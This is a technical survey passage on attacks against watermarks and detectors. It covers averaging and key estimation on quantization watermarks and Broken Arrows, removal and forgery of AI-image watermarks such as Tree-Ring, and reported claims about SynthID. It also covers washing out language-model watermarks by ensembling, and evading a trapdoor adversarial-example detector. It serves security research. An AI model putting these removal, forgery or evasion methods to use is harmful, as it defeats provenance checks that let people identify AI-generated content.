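Some quantization watermarks resist every statistic, at least under ideal conditions. One example is the same grid with α = 0.5 and no dither. Values carrying a 0 leave remainders spread evenly from 0 to 64, and values carrying a 1 leave remainders spread evenly from 64 to 128. If the two bits are equally common, the remainders of all the marked values together are spread evenly from 0 to 128. A secret shift moves them round the circle but leaves them evenly spread, so every shift produces the same distribution. Both versions of z therefore average zero, and no other function of the marked values can reveal the shift.

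Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González call this perfect secrecy and show how to achieve it for certain lattices and certain values of α. It depends on several conditions:

- The symbols must be equally likely and independent from block to block. If every image in the example carries a 1, the remainders fill only half the circle, the average of z has a length of 0.64, and its phase again gives the shift.
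- The attacker must not know the messages or any code that links them.
- The original values must be spread smoothly over many grid cells. Real images only approximate this, although Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González expect the resulting leak to be hard to exploit.

The choice of α may also conflict with robustness. With α = 0.5, some marked values lie at the boundary between the two bits, so even slight noise causes errors. Repeating each bit in several values could compensate, but Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González note that repetition rules out perfect secrecy.

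Two pixels that carry the same bit show why. Each pixel's remainders are evenly spread, but whenever one pixel's remainder is in its half of the circle for a 1, so is the other's. The attacker can multiply z for the first pixel by the complex conjugate of z for the second, which subtracts the second angle from the first and cancels the bit. The average of this product over many images has a length of about 0.41 and a phase equal to the difference between the two secret shifts. This recovers part of the key, even though the plain average and the transformed average of any single pixel contain no information about it.

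An attack is therefore possible if and only if the distribution of marked items depends on the key. Making the change depend on the image removes one kind of dependence, the shift in the mean, but others can remain, and an attacker who knows the embedding algorithm can work out where to look for them.

An attacker may not need a collection of images. *Watermark-Only Security Attack on DM-QIM Watermarking* studies an attacker who has a single marked item and no other information, a situation in which researchers had assumed that dithered QIM was secure. The attacker guesses keys, guided by subtle statistical regularities in the marked data. One simple way to check a guess, based on the circle calculation, is to subtract the dither that the guessed key would generate from every pixel, then average exp(2πi · y/64) over the resulting values y. If the marked values sit exactly on their grid points,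 the right key gives an average of length 1 and a wrong one gives an average near zero.

### Broken Arrows and the BOWS-2 contest

Furon and Bas designed Broken Arrows for BOWS-2, an international contest in which participants tried to remove watermarks while damaging the images as little as possible. It is a zero-bit watermark, which means it carries no message and the detector checks only whether the mark is present. As Quiring and colleagues pointed out, it has several secret patterns, and the one used depends on the image. It is therefore a good test of whether adapting the mark to the image protects a key that the owner reuses.

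The contest had several episodes. According to *Better security levels for broken arrows* (Xie, Furon and Fontaine, 2010), the first showed that the scheme was very robust, but security flaws emerged in the second and third, where attackers could observe many pictures marked with the same key. *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme* (Bas and Westfeld, 2009) presented two ways of estimating the key. Bas was one of the scheme's two designers.

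A simplified scheme of the same general kind shows how a key can leak even though the embedder adapts the mark to each image. Suppose the key is a single secret direction, and the correlation of unmarked images with it is bell-shaped around zero with standard deviation σ. The embedder adds σ to a positive correlation and subtracts σ from a negative one. Positive and negative changes are equally common, so the average of the marked images contains no trace of the direction. But the average square of the correlation rises from σ² to about 3.6σ², whereas it would rise only to 2σ² if the embedder chose the sign at random. Adapting the mark to the image makes the secret direction stand out more because every change strengthens the existing correlation.

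The same happens with several patterns. If the embedder picks, from ten unrelated directions, the one that already correlates most strongly with the image, the average square along each direction is about 1.5σ², compared with 1.1σ² if it picks at random. An attacker can look for directions of unusually high variance, as Doërr and Dugelay did with principal component analysis on video frames. She needs many images because she is looking for a few directions among thousands, and she must first filter out the picture content, which has high-variance directions of its own.

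Xie and colleagues, who included Furon, the scheme's other designer, acknowledged that the flaws "clearly prevent the use of" Broken Arrows in multimedia fingerprinting, where a distributor marks each customer's copy differently to trace leaks. They proposed three countermeasures to two recently published attacks. One was a modified embedding technique called Averaging Wavelet Coefficients, which they had introduced a year earlier to make the scheme more robust against the worst attack of the first episode. Another was to adjust the system's parameters so that embedding leaves a fainter trace. In their experiments, following the recommendations stopped both attacks. This protection is weaker than the perfect secrecy available to some quantization schemes, because an attacker who knows about the changes may find a different statistic that still depends on the key.

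Bas and Furon later proposed, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, a measure of security that doesn't refer to any particular attack. Many other keys may work as well as the original, so a key's nominal length can greatly overstate the effort of guessing one that works. Bas and Furon therefore define the effective key length by the probability of guessing a key equivalent to the original. They calculate it for two zero-bit schemes based on normalized correlation, which compares the direction of an image vector with a secret direction, regardless of the vector's length. They found that security depends on how the marked images are distributed within the region that the detector accepts, and that these schemes don't require a trade-off between security and robustness.

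## Averaging tested on modern image and audio watermarks

Many recent watermarks rely on neural networks, and some act inside an image generator before the picture exists. We can't tell from their design whether they leave a common pattern. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on ten image watermarks and two audio watermarks, using the difference of two averages described earlier. The version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, added two more image watermarks.

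### Ten image watermarks

Yang and colleagues divide watermarks into content-agnostic ones, which make roughly the same change to every image, and content-adaptive ones, which fit the change to the image. They estimated each watermark from n marked and n unmarked images, with n ranging from 5 to 5,000. In the paired setting, the unmarked images were the originals of the marked ones. In the unpaired setting, they came from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The researchers then subtracted each estimate from 100 marked images and ran the owner's detector on the results.

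The table reports AUC for Tree-Ring and RAWatermark, and bit accuracy (the share of message bits decoded correctly) for the others. For both metrics, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level.

| Watermark | Before the attack | 5 images, unpaired | 5,000 images, unpaired | 5,000 images, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| RAWatermark | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
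| DwtDctSvd | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| RoSteALS | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian Shading | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Stable Signature | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RivaGAN | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SSL | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| HiDDeN | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DwtDct | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 5,000 images, the first five watermarks, which Yang and colleagues class as content-agnostic, scored near or below chance. The other five hardly changed. Yang and colleagues say the adaptive methods stayed above 0.95, but SSL scored only 0.93 even before the attack. They report 0.56 for Gaussian Shading in the text and 0.46 in the table, but at either score the decoder is close to guessing.

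RAWatermark comes closest to the textbook case. Its AUC started at only 0.71, so the fall to 0.57 is modest, but the paired results show that a marked image is almost exactly x + w. A marked image typically differs from its original by about 9 grey levels per pixel, and subtracting a watermark estimated from five pairs cuts the difference to about 0.6.

If an attacker removed a mark perfectly, the detector could not distinguish the cleaned images from unmarked ones, and the AUC would be 0.5. Tree-Ring's AUC of 0.24 means that a cleaned image usually looks less marked than an image that never carried a mark, which suggests that the subtraction overshoots. The attack still works against the ordinary detector, which caught only 14% of the cleaned images at a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked ones. But an owner who expected the attack could also flag suspiciously low scores. Similarly, a RoSteALS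 decoder that gets 24% of the bits right gets 76% wrong, so the owner could recover most of the message by inverting every bit.

Averaging also revealed constant traces in some of the adaptive watermarks, such as a greenish tint in RivaGAN and a faint grid in Stable Signature. Subtracting these traces barely damaged the watermarks, presumably because the decoders don't rely on them.

### Why five images seem to work better than 5,000

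In the unpaired setting, RAWatermark's AUC was 0.13 with five images and 0.57 with 5,000, so it was lower when the estimate of the pattern was worse. The noise calculation for additive watermarks explains this. If photographs have a spread of 50 grey levels, the difference between two averages of five images contains noise of about 32 levels. Yang and colleagues measured damage of about 32 levels for RAWatermark, DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN, HiDDeN and DwtDct. With so few images, the attacker is mostly subtracting a mixture of ten unrelated pictures, so the damage is the same whichever watermark she is attacking.

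This damage alone can lower the scores of adaptive watermarks. With five unpaired images, SSL fell to 0.53 and RivaGAN to 0.74, although the 5,000-image results show that averaging doesn't defeat either. In the paired setting, where the picture content cancels, five images left them at 0.90 and 0.97. RAWatermark's paired score stayed at 0.50 for every n. Yang and colleagues also attribute the extra drop at small n to distortion. The small-n unpaired figures are therefore poor evidence that an attacker has found a watermark, and the 5,000-image figures are more reliable. Except with Gaussian Shading, visible damage mostly disappeared above about 50 images in the paired setting and 100 in the unpaired one.

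Collecting more images doesn't remove all the error in the unpaired setting. With 5,000 images the noise should be about 1 grey level, but the cleaned RAWatermark images still differed from their originals by about 10 grey levels, probably because the marked images came from a database of AI-generated pictures, whose mean image differs from that of ImageNet's photographs.

### Tree-Ring: a ring in the starting noise

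Tree-Ring marks pictures from latent diffusion models. Such a model starts with an array of random numbers, called the latent, removes a little noise from it at each of perhaps 50 steps while following a text prompt, and passes the result to a decoder that produces pixels. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 512-by-512 picture starts from four layers of 64 by 64 numbers. Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026), in *Forging Tree-Ring*, set out the procedure as the released code implements it:

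1. The owner draws a random latent and takes the Fourier transform of one layer, which expresses the layer as a sum of waves.
2. She overwrites the lowest frequencies, a disc of 317 coefficients, with a pattern of concentric rings that comes from the key.
3. She transforms the layer back and generates the picture as usual.
4. To check a picture, she runs the generation steps backwards, a procedure known as DDIM inversion, to estimate the latent it came from.
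5. She takes the Fourier transform again and compares the recovered coefficients f with the key pattern t.

The comparison uses the statistic

x = Σ ((fᵢ − tᵢ)/σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of f. A small x means a close match, and the detector converts it into a probability that it compares with a threshold.

The ring isn't added to the picture, and the generator that turns the latent into pixels is highly nonlinear. One might expect the mark to dissolve into the content, affecting where objects go and what they look like without leaving a pattern in the pixels. But averaging doesn't require an additive mark. Write G(z) for the picture that the generator makes from the latent z. The attacker's estimate approaches

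average of G(z) over latents with the ring − average of G(z) over ordinary latents

and if this difference isn't zero, the marked pictures share a fixed pattern. For Tree-Ring, Yang and colleagues found ripples that spread from the corners of the image and overlap in the centre. A ring in the Fourier transform corresponds to a ripple in the latent. Each position in the latent corresponds to an 8-by-8 block of pixels, and a plausible explanation is that the generator preserves some of the broad light and dark structure of its starting noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that part of the ripple probably passes straight through to the picture.

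They also averaged the starting noise recovered by inversion. This requires a suitable diffusion model but no unmarked images, because ordinary starting noise averages to zero. The Fourier transform of the average showed a ring nearly identical to the key. As with quantization watermarks, transforming each sample before averaging helps the attacker.

Ordinary robustness tests had not exposed this weakness. Yang and colleagues blurred images until a cat's eyes disappeared, added noise with a standard deviation of 100, and brightened images eightfold, and Tree-Ring's detector still found the mark. Subtracting the ripple made the detector miss the mark, with much less damage to the picture.

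Yang and colleagues also used the ripple to forge watermarks. When they added it to clean images, the detector accepted all of them as marked at the 1% threshold, even when the estimate came from only five images. This small-sample result is more convincing than the one for removal, because leftover picture content can easily disturb a mark but is unlikely to reproduce a secret ring. The forged images lay slightly further from the key than genuinely watermarked ones, but with 500 images in the average, the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

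### Several keys

When the attacker's collection contained three Tree-Ring patterns instead of one, subtracting the average of 5,000 images left the AUC above 0.7. Yang and colleagues report an AUC below 0.2 for one pattern, a little lower than in the table. Detection should improve somewhat with three patterns, because the attacker's average is then a blend of them.

Yang and colleagues call this a mitigation that doesn't fix the underlying problem. Their attacker only subtracted the blend. In their video attacks, Doërr and Dugelay sorted the estimates into groups before averaging them. The same step might work here, particularly after inversion, since every inverted latent contains a whole ring.

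For DwtDctSvd, mixing patterns protected the watermark in the paired setting much as it did for Tree-Ring, but in the unpaired setting accuracy fell below 0.1 once the collection contained more than four patterns. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this drop and count it as a case where using several keys can backfire. If the figure is bit accuracy, their usual measure for this watermark, the attack inverted more than 90% of the bits, so an owner could still read the message by inverting the extracted bits.

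Tamim and colleagues note that Tree-Ring works poorly with many keys, and that Ci and colleagues proposed a variant, RingID, to improve this. Yang and colleagues included RingID in the published version of their study and found that averaging its watermarked images produced concentric rings with bright spots in the centre. Although RingID is designed to distinguish many keys, it still leaves a common pattern in images that share a key.

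Marks from different owners can even help an attacker who averages differently marked versions of the same content, as colluding film customers do. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* applies this to language models, whose watermarks slightly shift the probabilities of the next word. Different providers' shifts are usually independent, so averaging the probabilities from three to five models cancelled them.

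### Two audio watermarks

Yang and colleagues ran the same experiment on two-second speech clips. Subtracting the average pattern lowered AudioSeal's detection accuracy from 1.0 to about 0.75, whether or not the attacker had the original recordings. This is a weaker result than the one for Tree-Ring. The pattern from 5,000 paired clips was more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech, so an attacker can subtract it without audible damage.

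The attack made the other watermark, WavMark, easier to read. Its bit accuracy rose from below 0.8 to 1.0 when n was large. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic bias related to the message, but they don't know how it arises. The average also showed that the mark was mostly in the first second of the clip and below 6 kHz. An attacker could use this to cut out the marked part.

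### Attacks from a single image

Later attacks on latent watermarks often don't require averaging. Müller and colleagues found that Tree-Ring's pattern can still be recovered when an image is inverted with a different diffusion model from the one that generated it. An attacker can therefore take one marked image, estimate its starting noise with a public model, and generate an unrelated watermarked picture from that noise. Tamim and colleagues repeated the attack with the released code. The detector accepted all six genuine images, none of six clean ones and five of six forgeries. Six trials with a single key give only a rough success rate, but they confirm that the attack works outside the original laboratory.

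As with undisturbed quantization marks, one sample can be enough for a forger. Using several keys doesn't help here, because she only needs to copy the key of the image she has.

*Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (2025) compares four latent watermarks. Its method removed Tree-Ring but had more trouble with Gaussian Shading, RingID and WIND. Forgery was generally easier than removal, especially for those three. The paper suggests that these three watermarks are harder to remove because they encode more than one pattern, and that Tree-Ring is harder to forge on a fixed budget because its pattern occupies only part of the starting noise.

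Other work has removed Tree-Ring without estimating the watermark. *Removing Watermarks with Partial Regeneration using Semantic Information* (2025) regenerates parts of an image with a generative model. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) reports that a small geometric change was enough. This fits a reproduction by Hwang and colleagues, described by Tamim and colleagues, that measured an AUC of 0.463 on rotated images, where the original Tree-Ring paper had reported 0.935. The AUC was low because rotating the pixels doesn't correspond to rotating the latent. But Tree-Ring's robustness depends heavily on which change the attacker makes, and *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) reports a perfect AUC against one of the filtering attacks in Stirmark, a long-established robustness benchmark.

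Some designers respond to this forgery by tying the mark to the image's content. Tamim and colleagues describe two such schemes. MetaSeal uses cryptographic signatures that depend on the image, and SemBind links the latent mark to the image's meaning, so that a latent taken from one picture fails verification on an unrelated one. Tying the mark to content should also weaken any pattern that all images share, but as with quantization, other statistics may still depend on the key.

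### A claim about SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID is probably the best-known commercial watermark for AI images. Google introduced it in 2023 and says in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that it has since marked more than 20 billion items. In *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed (2026) reports that a software developer claims to have reverse-engineered SynthID and to be able to strip the mark from generated images or insert it into other works. Weatherbed's answer to the title's question is "Kind of, but not really," and Google says the developer's claim is untrue.

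AI Directory's *developer claims google synthid watermark can be copied or weakened* reports that a developer using the name Aloshdenny published a write-up and code. The developer says the analysis involved averaging and about 200 images generated with Google's Gemini, without any special access, and claims only to weaken the mark in some images so that detectors struggle to recognise it. The published evidence comes from the developer. Without an independent measurement of how often Google's detector misses altered images or accepts forged ones, it doesn't establish that averaging defeats SynthID.

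### Watermarks designed to be undetectable

Gaussian Shading, like Tree-Ring, marks the starting noise, or latent. Its basic version uses the key to fix the sign of every number in the latent and leaves the sizes random. Each image looks ordinary by itself, but the latents of all images made with the same key have the same signs. Averaging these latents gives about 0.8 times the secret sign at each position. The repetition can also be visible in the images. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, generated several pictures of a rose from one prompt, and under Gaussian Shading the flower always appeared in the same place.

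Gunn and colleagues also choose the signs of the latent, but they use a fresh sequence for every image. The sequences come from a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose output looks random to anyone without the key. In their main experiments, the key contains about 16,000 secret triples of positions. In each triple, the product of the three signs is the same in about 95% of marked images. If the product is usually positive for positions 5, 900 and 12,000, the signs there are usually +++, +−−, −+− or −−+. These four combinations are equally common, so each sign alone is positive half the time, and each pair agrees half the time. Averaging the latents therefore gives zero. The owner detects the mark by checking how many triples have the right product.

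The formal guarantee covers far more than averages. Let A be any efficient algorithm that can request as many images as it has time for and then answers 1 or 0. Undetectability means that for every constant c

|Pr[A answers 1 on marked images] − Pr[A answers 1 on unmarked images]| ≤ O(n⁻ᶜ)

where n is now the size of the latent. Averaging, clustering and principal component analysis are all efficient algorithms, so none of them should reveal anything. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) equates undetectability with the secrecy that steganography aims for, where an observer can't tell that there is a hidden message at all. The guarantee depends on an unproven assumption, which *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) states as the sub-exponential hardness of learning parity with noise. This is the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from many sums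 of its bits when some of the sums are wrong.

Gunn and colleagues tested their scheme by training a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. The network did no better than chance on new images. It learned to perfectly recognise every other watermark they tried, including RivaGAN, SSL, Stable Signature and DwtDct, which had all survived averaging in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Adapting to the content protected those marks from subtraction, but the network could still detect them.

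The guarantee describes what happens as n grows, but real latents have a fixed size. Gunn and colleagues warn against using their scheme where undetectability is critical, because their parameters fall outside the range the proof covers. A rough calculation shows why. A latent of 16,384 numbers has about 730 billion possible triples, of which about one in 46 million is part of the key. An attacker who could recover the signs exactly would need only about 60 images to recognise a secret triple by averaging the product of its three signs. Imperfect inversion would raise that number, but 46 million candidates are not many for a computer. The scheme's security therefore depends on how hard it is to find a triple whose average reveals the key.

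*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the code more systematically. The attack assumes a version with a public key, which lets anyone embed the mark but only the owner detect it. It recovers part of the secret key from the public key. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations for the image watermark, compared with the 2¹²⁸ that cryptographers usually aim for. They also found weak keys, in which two positions of the code always agree apart from noise. Their formula implies that about 99% of keys are weak at the settings Gunn and colleagues used, with triples and a 512-bit message. For such a pair, the average product of only two signs reveals the watermark, as it did for quantization schemes that repeat a bit. Wang and colleagues recommend larger parameters and a different way of generating keys.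 They think image watermarks of this kind may remain practical, but with weaker guarantees than the theory promises.

An undetectable watermark may still be open to removal or forgery. Gunn and colleagues found that existing removal attacks could not erase their mark without visibly degrading the image, but their theorem doesn't rule out better attacks. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) studies removal from latent watermarks, and *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who can also query the detector. A forger could reuse the encrypted signs from one marked image in a new picture without the key. Gunn and colleagues say that an extension of their scheme with unforgeable attribution would provably resist spoofing.

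## The trapdoor defence and its averaged signature

An attacker has no marked samples to collect from a trapdoored classifier, but she can make her own by attacking the model. In 2020, such an attack recovered the secret the detector relies on.

### Planting the trapdoor

Most earlier defences tried to repair a classifier's weaknesses or to hide its gradients, and stronger attacks overcame them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed adding a weakness that attackers would find easily, and then watching for it. To protect a class t, the owner blends a random pattern δ faintly into some of her training images:

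x′ = (1 − m) x + m δ

The mask m is zero outside a small patch and about 0.1 inside it. To protect a single class, Shan and colleagues used a 6×6-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the patch. To protect every class, they gave each one its own set of five smaller squares scattered over the image.

The owner labels the blended images as t and trains the classifier F to minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ ℓ(t, F(x + Δ))

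where ℓ is the loss, y is the true label, x + Δ is shorthand for the blended image, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images, and the second teaches it to answer t whenever the pattern is present. In the experiments, the trapdoors worked on at least 97% of test images, even in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes and a trapdoor for each. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point at most.

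As with the sticky note on the stop sign, the change depends on the pixels underneath. If δ is 200 at some pixel and m is 0.1, a value of 50 rises by 15 and a value of 150 rises by only 5. Averaging would still reveal δ, because the trapdoored images average 0.9 times the mean image plus 0.1 times δ, and someone who had them and knew m and the mean image could solve for δ. If each pixel's value has a spread of 50 grey levels across photographs, the error would be about 10 grey levels after 2,000 images. Someone with a single trapdoored image and its original could calculate δ as (x′ − 0.9x)/0.1, which would be accurate to within 5 grey levels because x′ is rounded to whole numbers.

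Shan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker has the model and all its internal values, but not the training images or the detector.

### Recognising an attack

After training, the owner passes many trapdoored images through the network and averages their activations:

S = E[g(x + Δ)]

Here g(x) is the vector of activations just before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The average S is the trapdoor signature. When the classifier assigns a new input to class t, the detector measures the cosine similarity between that input's activations and S:

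cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (|g(x)| |S|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector flags the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The owner sets this threshold using ordinary images, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, would cause a false alarm.

Shan and colleagues tried six standard attacks, none adapted to the defence, on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs of objects, and faces. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught between 94% and 100% of the adversarial examples in every combination of attack and task, whether the owner protected one class or all of them.

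Shan and colleagues also ran a control on the traffic-sign task. In a classifier without a trapdoor, the same comparison did not clearly separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. The similarity the detector picks up must therefore come largely from the planted pattern rather than from something all adversarial examples share. The detector also caught 97% to 100% of attacks that pushed the classifier toward very confident wrong answers, and all of them at the highest confidence settings. Such attacks had defeated an earlier detector. Shan and colleagues explain that these attacks are more likely to follow the strong shortcut the trapdoor provides.

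### Two theorems and the step they leave out

Theorem 1 concerns a trapdoor that sends almost any input to class t, failing with probability at most μ. The theorem states that if an attack produces an input whose activations point in nearly the same direction as those of the trapdoored input, the attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

Theorem 2 allows the attacker's images to come from a different distribution than the owner's. It measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ρ, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if a trapdoor works on 97% of the owner's images (μ = 0.03) and the distance is 0.05, the attack succeeds with probability at least 92%.

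Both theorems say that an attack which resembles the trapdoor will succeed. The detector needs the converse, that an attack which succeeds will resemble the trapdoor. The paper's abstract claims a proof that trapdoors shape attacks in this way, but the theorems assume the resemblance at the outset. (The proof also treats vectors with high cosine similarity as nearly equal, although they may differ in length.)

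Shan and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper. They write that the trapdoor is sufficient but not necessary for a successful attack, and that their analysis does not prove that an attacker will always follow it. They rely on the detection rates to support that claim. Zhang and colleagues address the same gap in the proof when they argue that a trapdoor need not steer gradients at all.

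### Averaging the attacker's own examples

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, showed how an attacker can estimate S without seeing a trapdoored image. She runs an ordinary attack A on many images of her own, passes the resulting adversarial examples through the network, and averages their activations:

S̃ = E[g(A(x))]

This is the owner's formula with A(x) in place of x + Δ. She can evaluate it because she has the model, and she can generate as many samples as she likes.

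The estimate works because the trap works. The detector catches adversarial examples by their resemblance to S, so each one that it would catch is a noisy sample of S. Suppose that every example has cosine similarity c with the signature, and that what remains of its activation vector points in an unrelated direction each time. The average of n examples then has similarity

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

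| Similarity of one example to S | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These figures are an illustration, and real examples will be less tidy. If many of the attacks also exploit the same natural weakness of the classifier, the activations linked to that weakness survive the averaging too. But some shared activations belong in the estimate, because all inputs that the network assigns to class t have certain activations in common, and the true signature includes them.

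Once the attacker knows S, she can look for adversarial examples that do not resemble it. Using the true signature, Carlini reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of his examples at a false positive rate of 10%. He changed no pixel by more than 8 grey levels out of 255. According to Carlini, the defence's designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. They had also claimed 0.76 against the strongest attack designed to evade the detector, and that attack could change the image 6.3 times as much as Carlini's. He says that a simpler version of his attack, with the same formulation as one of theirs, reduced the AUC to 0.46, and he could not explain why theirs had failed.

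An AUC of 0.02 means that the adversarial examples nearly always looked less like the trapdoor than ordinary images did. An owner could respond by flagging inputs with suspiciously low similarity, as with Tree-Ring after subtraction. That would catch these examples, but an attacker who knows S could aim for an ordinary level of similarity instead of the lowest possible.

Carlini says the defence is also broken when the attacker has only the estimate S̃, but he gives no separate figure for that case. Shan and colleagues, who proposed the defence, provide better evidence. Carlini approached them after a conference had accepted their paper, and they worked with him on two attacks and included the results in the final version. One attack uses the true signature. The other, which they call the vault attack, estimates it from adversarial examples computed on many images. They conclude that both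 "effectively break" the basic defence, which has one trapdoor per class and uses the full signature. The detector caught more of the vault attacks than of those using the true signature, which they attribute to errors in the estimate that an attacker could probably reduce.

So an averaging attack on trapdoors exists, which Zhang and colleagues had only suggested. Carlini doesn't mention watermarking and seems to have got the idea from the logic of the defence.

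Carlini also argues against relying on any single signature. Suppose an attacker can find two adversarial examples for the same image whose activation vectors are at right angles, and submits one of them at random. He says the detector then cannot catch more than half of the attacks. Strictly, this holds only for thresholds above about 0.71, because a signature halfway between the two vectors would have that similarity to both. The argument still shows that the defence depends on the trap capturing almost everything an attacker might find, which the theorems don't establish.

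### The signature is not the pattern

The attacker recovers S, a direction in feature space, but not the pixel pattern δ or the position of the patch. In the watermarking attacks, the average was an image that she could subtract from other images. Here it is a list of activations, and many different images can produce similar activations.

An adversarial example can produce activations similar to the trapdoor's without containing the trapdoor pattern. With a mask of 0.1, the trapdoor can change a pixel by up to about 25 grey levels, whereas Carlini limited his attacker to 8. An attack within that limit often couldn't reproduce the pattern even if it found the right pixels. It can instead make small changes elsewhere in the image that have a similar effect on the activations. Applying the watermarking attack directly would mean averaging the pixel differences A(x) − x, and the result might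 look nothing like the trapdoor.

Knowing the pattern would be of limited use to an attacker. Shan and colleagues tested one who knows the trapdoor exactly, retrains a copy of the classifier to forget it, and computes adversarial examples on that copy. The detector missed most of these examples, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the trapdoored classifier. Examples computed on the original classifier, from before the owner added the trapdoor, fooled the trapdoored one at most 3% of the time. Shan and colleagues suggest that learning the trapdoor changes the classifier enough that attacks computed on the other versions no longer work on it.

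The pattern is valuable mainly because an attacker who has both it and the model can compute the signature S as the owner did, by adding the pattern to her own images. She can also obtain S without the pattern by averaging adversarial examples.

The attacker needs access to the network's activations. Shan and colleagues also considered an attacker who can only query the classifier and trains a substitute on its outputs. The substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples generated with it. This attacker has many trapped examples but can't see how the original network represents them. Averaging the substitute's activations gives her a signature for the substitute, which need not match the owner's.

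### Resistance to backdoor detectors

Shan and colleagues report that trapdoors also resist tools for finding and removing backdoors. One such tool, which prunes neurons that seem redundant, lowered the trapdoored classifiers' accuracy by more than 32 percentage points. Fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples computed on the pruned versions fooled the originals.

Other tools look for a class that behaves differently from the rest. The best known is Neural Cleanse, whose designers acknowledge that it fails if more than 36% of the classes have a backdoor. Shan and colleagues ran it on classifiers with a trapdoor for every class, and it detected none of them.

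This result supports only the claim that searching for a class that stands out fails when none does. It does not rule out that an attacker could reconstruct the trigger of a class she already suspects. It also has no bearing on the averaging attack, in which she attacks a chosen target class repeatedly and averages the results, without comparing classes.

### The amended defence

Shan and colleagues responded with changes they describe as preliminary. The detector can compare a random subset of neurons, drawn from several of the network's later layers, instead of the whole activation vector. The owner can change this subset at any time. In the traffic-sign classifier, about 900 randomly chosen neurons were enough to detect more than 96% of ordinary attacks. The owner can also plant several trapdoors for each class.

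They tested these measures on the handwritten digits. Without them, the attack that uses the true signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time. Its success rate fell to about 40% when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. The vault attack's success rate fell below 40% when they combined random neurons with several trapdoors. Each figure comes from ten attacks on each of five models, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

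Random selection of neurons makes evasion harder, but it doesn't hide the signature. Each neuron's average activation on trapdoored inputs is still constant, and an attacker who has the model can average every layer at once. Her estimate then covers any subset of neurons that the detector might use. She doesn't know which subset it will check next, so she has to find an example that passes for most of them.

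Using several trapdoors is equivalent to using Doërr and Dugelay's pool of watermark patterns, and the vault attack gets round it in the same way, by clustering the adversarial examples and estimating a signature for each cluster. Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the number of trapdoors, and found that adding more brought only small benefits.

Carlini did not analyse the amended version and left its strength as an open question. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), which Carlini co-wrote, tested a version with random neuron selection on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. The defence's designers had reported a 2% success rate for an attack under the same limit on pixel changes. Even at a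 false positive rate of 50%, the new attack succeeded 92% to 93% of the time according to the paper's table, or more than 99.9% according to its text. The designers confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the detector, which the original threat model rules out. They showed that random neuron selection doesn't protect the defence once the attacker knows the signature. Their result doesn't show how well an averaged estimate would work in place of the true signature. The digit experiments are still the main evidence on that question.

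Also in 2021, He, Zhu and colleagues presented a black-box attack on the defence in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*. They report that the detector can't distinguish the attack's adversarial examples from ordinary images of the target class, and that the attack works against several configurations and variants of the defence. Keeping the signature secret is therefore not enough either, at least when the attacker can submit inputs to the detector and observe its response.

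### Trapdoors since 2021

The original defence still appears in reviews such as *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), which describes its high detection rates and its tests against adaptive attacks (those tailored to a particular defence). Newer work mostly applies the idea of a trap to other problems, and what an attacker could average depends on the problem.

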